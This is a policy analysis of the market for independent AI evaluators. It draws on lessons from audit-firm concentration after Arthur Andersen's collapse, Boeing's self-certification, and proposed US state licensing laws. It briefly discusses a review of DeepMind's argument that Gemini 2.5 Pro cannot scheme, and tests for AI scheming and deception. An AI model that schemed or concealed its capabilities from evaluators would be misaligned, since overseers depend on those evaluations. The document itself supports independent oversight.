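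Replacing Andersen went rather well. Every client in the study had a new auditor within ten months of the indictment. Auditors follow common standards, so a new firm did not have to invent a way of examining each company. *Competition for Andersen's Clients* (Kohlbeck, Mayhew and colleagues, 2008) describes how the Big 4 also bought some of Andersen's American offices. Some clients could therefore keep the local office they knew.

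Accountancy Age's *The impact of another Andersen* reports a study which found that clients paid significantly higher fees if they stayed with an Andersen office after another firm bought it. Where nobody bought the local office, firms competed for its clients with large discounts. Small companies that moved early also paid less, because they had plenty of auditors to choose from.

Arthur Andersen's collapse left large companies with fewer choices of auditor. Eight big accounting firms had dominated the market in the 1980s, and mergers had already reduced them to five. If those five had been equal in size, losing one would have raised the concentration index from 2,000 to 2,500. A particular client could have far fewer than four choices. Suppose one of the Big 4 audits a bank and another designs its accounting systems. If the auditor fails, independence rules exclude the firm that designed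 the systems, which leaves two. If one of those lacks staff who understand banking, the bank has a single candidate. GAO found that two firms audited 95 per cent of the assets of listed oil companies.

Smaller firms did not grow to fill the gap. On average, each of the Big 4 had almost three times as many partners worldwide as the next three firms, and over five times as many other professional staff. GAO simulated mergers among the smaller firms and found that the merged firms would still be too small to compete seriously for the largest clients. Licensing also made expansion harder, because a firm expanding nationally had to pay for state licences for staff across the country.

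Five years later, GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) found that the Big 4 audited 98 per cent of companies with revenues above $1 billion in 2006, the same share as in 2002. Their share of companies with revenues below $100 million had halved, from 44 to 22 per cent. Smaller firms had the same professional status in both markets, but they could staff only the small clients' audits. Over 70 per cent of the smaller firms were not trying to win large public companies as clients.

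The evidence on audit quality is reassuring but limited. In 2003 GAO found no research that linked changes in quality to concentration, and experts disagreed about whether quality was rising or falling. By 2008 many of the people it surveyed and interviewed thought audits had improved, and some credited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law Congress passed after Enron. That law changed auditing while the market was becoming more concentrated, so the two effects are hard to separate. Many of the opinions also came from the audited companies, which may value things in an auditor that investors do not.

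GAO concluded in 2008 that concentration among audit firms was having no significant adverse effect and required no immediate action. It also warned that losing another large firm would further reduce choice and might raise fees. Some large companies had made sure that at least one other firm would remain independent enough to take over their audit. A ministry could likewise keep a standby evaluator eligible by not hiring it for work that would disqualify it.

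### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Andersen's licence did not protect its independence from Enron. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit could have lost Andersen the consulting fees as well as the audit fee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted such consulting, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

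The US government relies on a similar arrangement when it buys cloud computing. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, reports that cloud companies pay the nominally independent assessors who check their security claims for the government. The small federal office meant to ensure that these services are secure was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. If the office can do less checking itself, the assessors' work and their conflict of interest both matter more.

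This doesn't prove that the assessments are bad. Firms commonly pay for their own inspections, and an assessor with many clients can lose one without much harm. The arrangement is most worrying when a few clients provide most of the income, as they would for a commercial evaluator of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields see a threat to independence when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator with five equal frontier clients would get 20 per cent from each, exceeding both limits unless it also found other work. The limit may therefore have to be higher for AI, which would weaken the protection.

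Employment can put even more pressure on an assessor than fees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let some Boeing employees act as its representatives in certifying Boeing's aircraft. They had a formal duty to the FAA, but Boeing controlled their careers. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had certified 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts itself, and that in internal surveys 39 per cent of these representatives perceived undue pressure from management. Outside evaluators who work inside an AI developer are better placed because another organisation employs them, but they still depend on the developer for access.

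### Competence without an agreed standard

AI evaluation is not yet a profession in this sense. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes AI safety practices as immature compared with those of other safety-critical industries. Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Anyone can claim to be an evaluator, and a buyer has to judge the claim from publications and reputation.

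*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, found the same gap. It reports that outside auditors in one FAA certification scheme must complete training in a recognised quality standard, whereas over half of the documents on AI audits did not specify an auditor's role. More than 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the gap partly reflects how new the field is.

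Barrett and colleagues' own review shows why competence is hard to define. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm. They found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". They also challenged the premise that an AI would need great skill at concealment to do such harm. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which involved no concealment, crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024.

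These findings were useful, and some of the team had never before worked on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A licence that required several years of such work would have excluded them. But others on the team had long experience of safety engineering, so the team might have satisfied a rule that required only its leader to have a licence.

### Licensed verifiers and accredited auditors

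Several American states have begun to license or register outside evaluators, which the laws often call independent verification organisations. Kalkar and colleagues compare the main laws and bills.

| Measure | Status | Who would approve evaluators | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A state department, for a pilot with up to five | No |
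| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No body named | Large frontier developers need yearly audits by a competent, financially independent auditor |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | The state attorney general | No |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | The Commerce Department | Very large developers, twice a year |

These measures could affect supply differently. California's approval works as a certificate of quality, because a developer may still hire someone without it. The federal bill would be much stricter, because it would require assessments and allow only licensed evaluators to do them. Illinois guarantees demand for auditors but leaves open who decides whether they are competent.

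Kalkar and colleagues propose approving evaluators for particular kinds of work. An organisation approved to assess AI tutors in schools would not automatically be allowed to assess cyberattack skills. Individual evaluators would take practical tests, some of them hidden in their ordinary work so that they could not prepare. A separate body would inspect completed evaluations and could suspend or withdraw approval.

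Brundage and colleagues make a related proposal for auditing whole companies, with four levels of assurance. Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of frontier AI. The first level corresponds to the best current practice, and the second requires more confidential information and relies less on what the company says. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even an excellent auditor cannot currently guarantee that it would detect a company determined to deceive it.

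Their accreditation programme would have a basic tier in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards and could revoke accreditation. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it. That would help a European buyer worried about depending on US government decisions.

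The paper would require auditors to document their methods and evidence well enough for another auditor with the same access to reproduce the key steps. This is one of its less prominent requirements, but it would do the most to make audit teams replaceable. If the first team left, its successor could work from those records, though it would still lack the first team's familiarity with the company.

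### Whether licensing would shrink the market

A licence risks removing suppliers from a market that already has very few. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Rules on conflicts of interest would already exclude some of the best qualified, and a licence would exclude more.

Licensing by subject could also slow an emergency replacement. Today, METR could partly take over Apollo Research's tests for scheming if the developer agreed. If METR were licensed to measure what agents can do but not to test for deception, it would first have to apply for a second licence. Replacing Apollo would then mean waiting for the regulator as well as negotiating access.

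Supporters can answer that credentials eventually attract suppliers. Brundage and colleagues point to product testing, where demand for independent checks led to many qualified laboratories, and suggest training academic researchers who already have much of the technical skill. A credential could also help unknown newcomers by giving buyers some evidence of competence besides a famous name. But a handful of large organisations still dominate product testing, partly because they can spread the cost of many accreditations. GAO examined a proposal to accredit smaller audit firms to help them overcome their lack of reputation, and people in the market doubted that it would help much.

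Licensing could also certify the wrong skills. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator may apply a test perfectly even though the test cannot support the conclusion. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the outcomes of a clinical trial or the standards for a safe aircraft. A detailed licensing exam written now could entrench today's methods and discourage people with better ones.

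Professional rules usually change slowly. In August 2023, the ABA amended Rule 1.16 to make explicit a lawyer's duty to look into a client's purposes. Six jurisdictions had adopted similar changes by March 2026, according to the D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee. A leading AI developer that releases a model every two months would have released about 15 in that time. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want to introduce requirements in stages, as reliable methods appear.

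Common training makes evaluators easier to exchange, but people who learned the same methods are likely to miss the same things. Kalkar and colleagues already worry about a "monoculture", because many evaluators share social circles and ideas about AI risk with the developers' staff. A replacement with the same training may produce a report in the same format and on schedule, yet repeat the original mistake. Good standards would therefore specify in some detail how to record evidence and leave the choice of tests fairly open.

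A small market also makes discipline harder. A licence protects the public only if the authority is willing to withdraw it, and in a market of four firms, withdrawing one licence would remove a quarter of the suppliers. After Andersen's collapse, some people proposed that regulators punish the responsible partners and spare the firm. Critics told GAO that sparing firms might give them less reason to do good work. While there are so few AI evaluation organisations, suspending individuals first seems better, provided the authority can still close a firm that tolerates repeated misconduct.

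Voluntary certification looks more useful for now than an exclusive licence, because it would give buyers information about competence without forbidding anyone to work. Governments could still set strict requirements for work where a mistake would be very serious, such as tests that use classified data. For other work, they could follow Brundage and colleagues and let people without accreditation do limited technical tasks under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the result.

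Even before licensing begins, public bodies could require every evaluator they pay to give notice before leaving, finish urgent work where possible, and keep files that a successor can use. They could also grant a temporary certificate to a competent team that steps in during an emergency, and examine its qualifications afterwards. If an evaluator then dropped out 14 days before a model's release, its replacement could start working from the first team's evidence as soon as the developer gave it access. The developer could still delay that access, because a certificate would not give the replacement a right to it.
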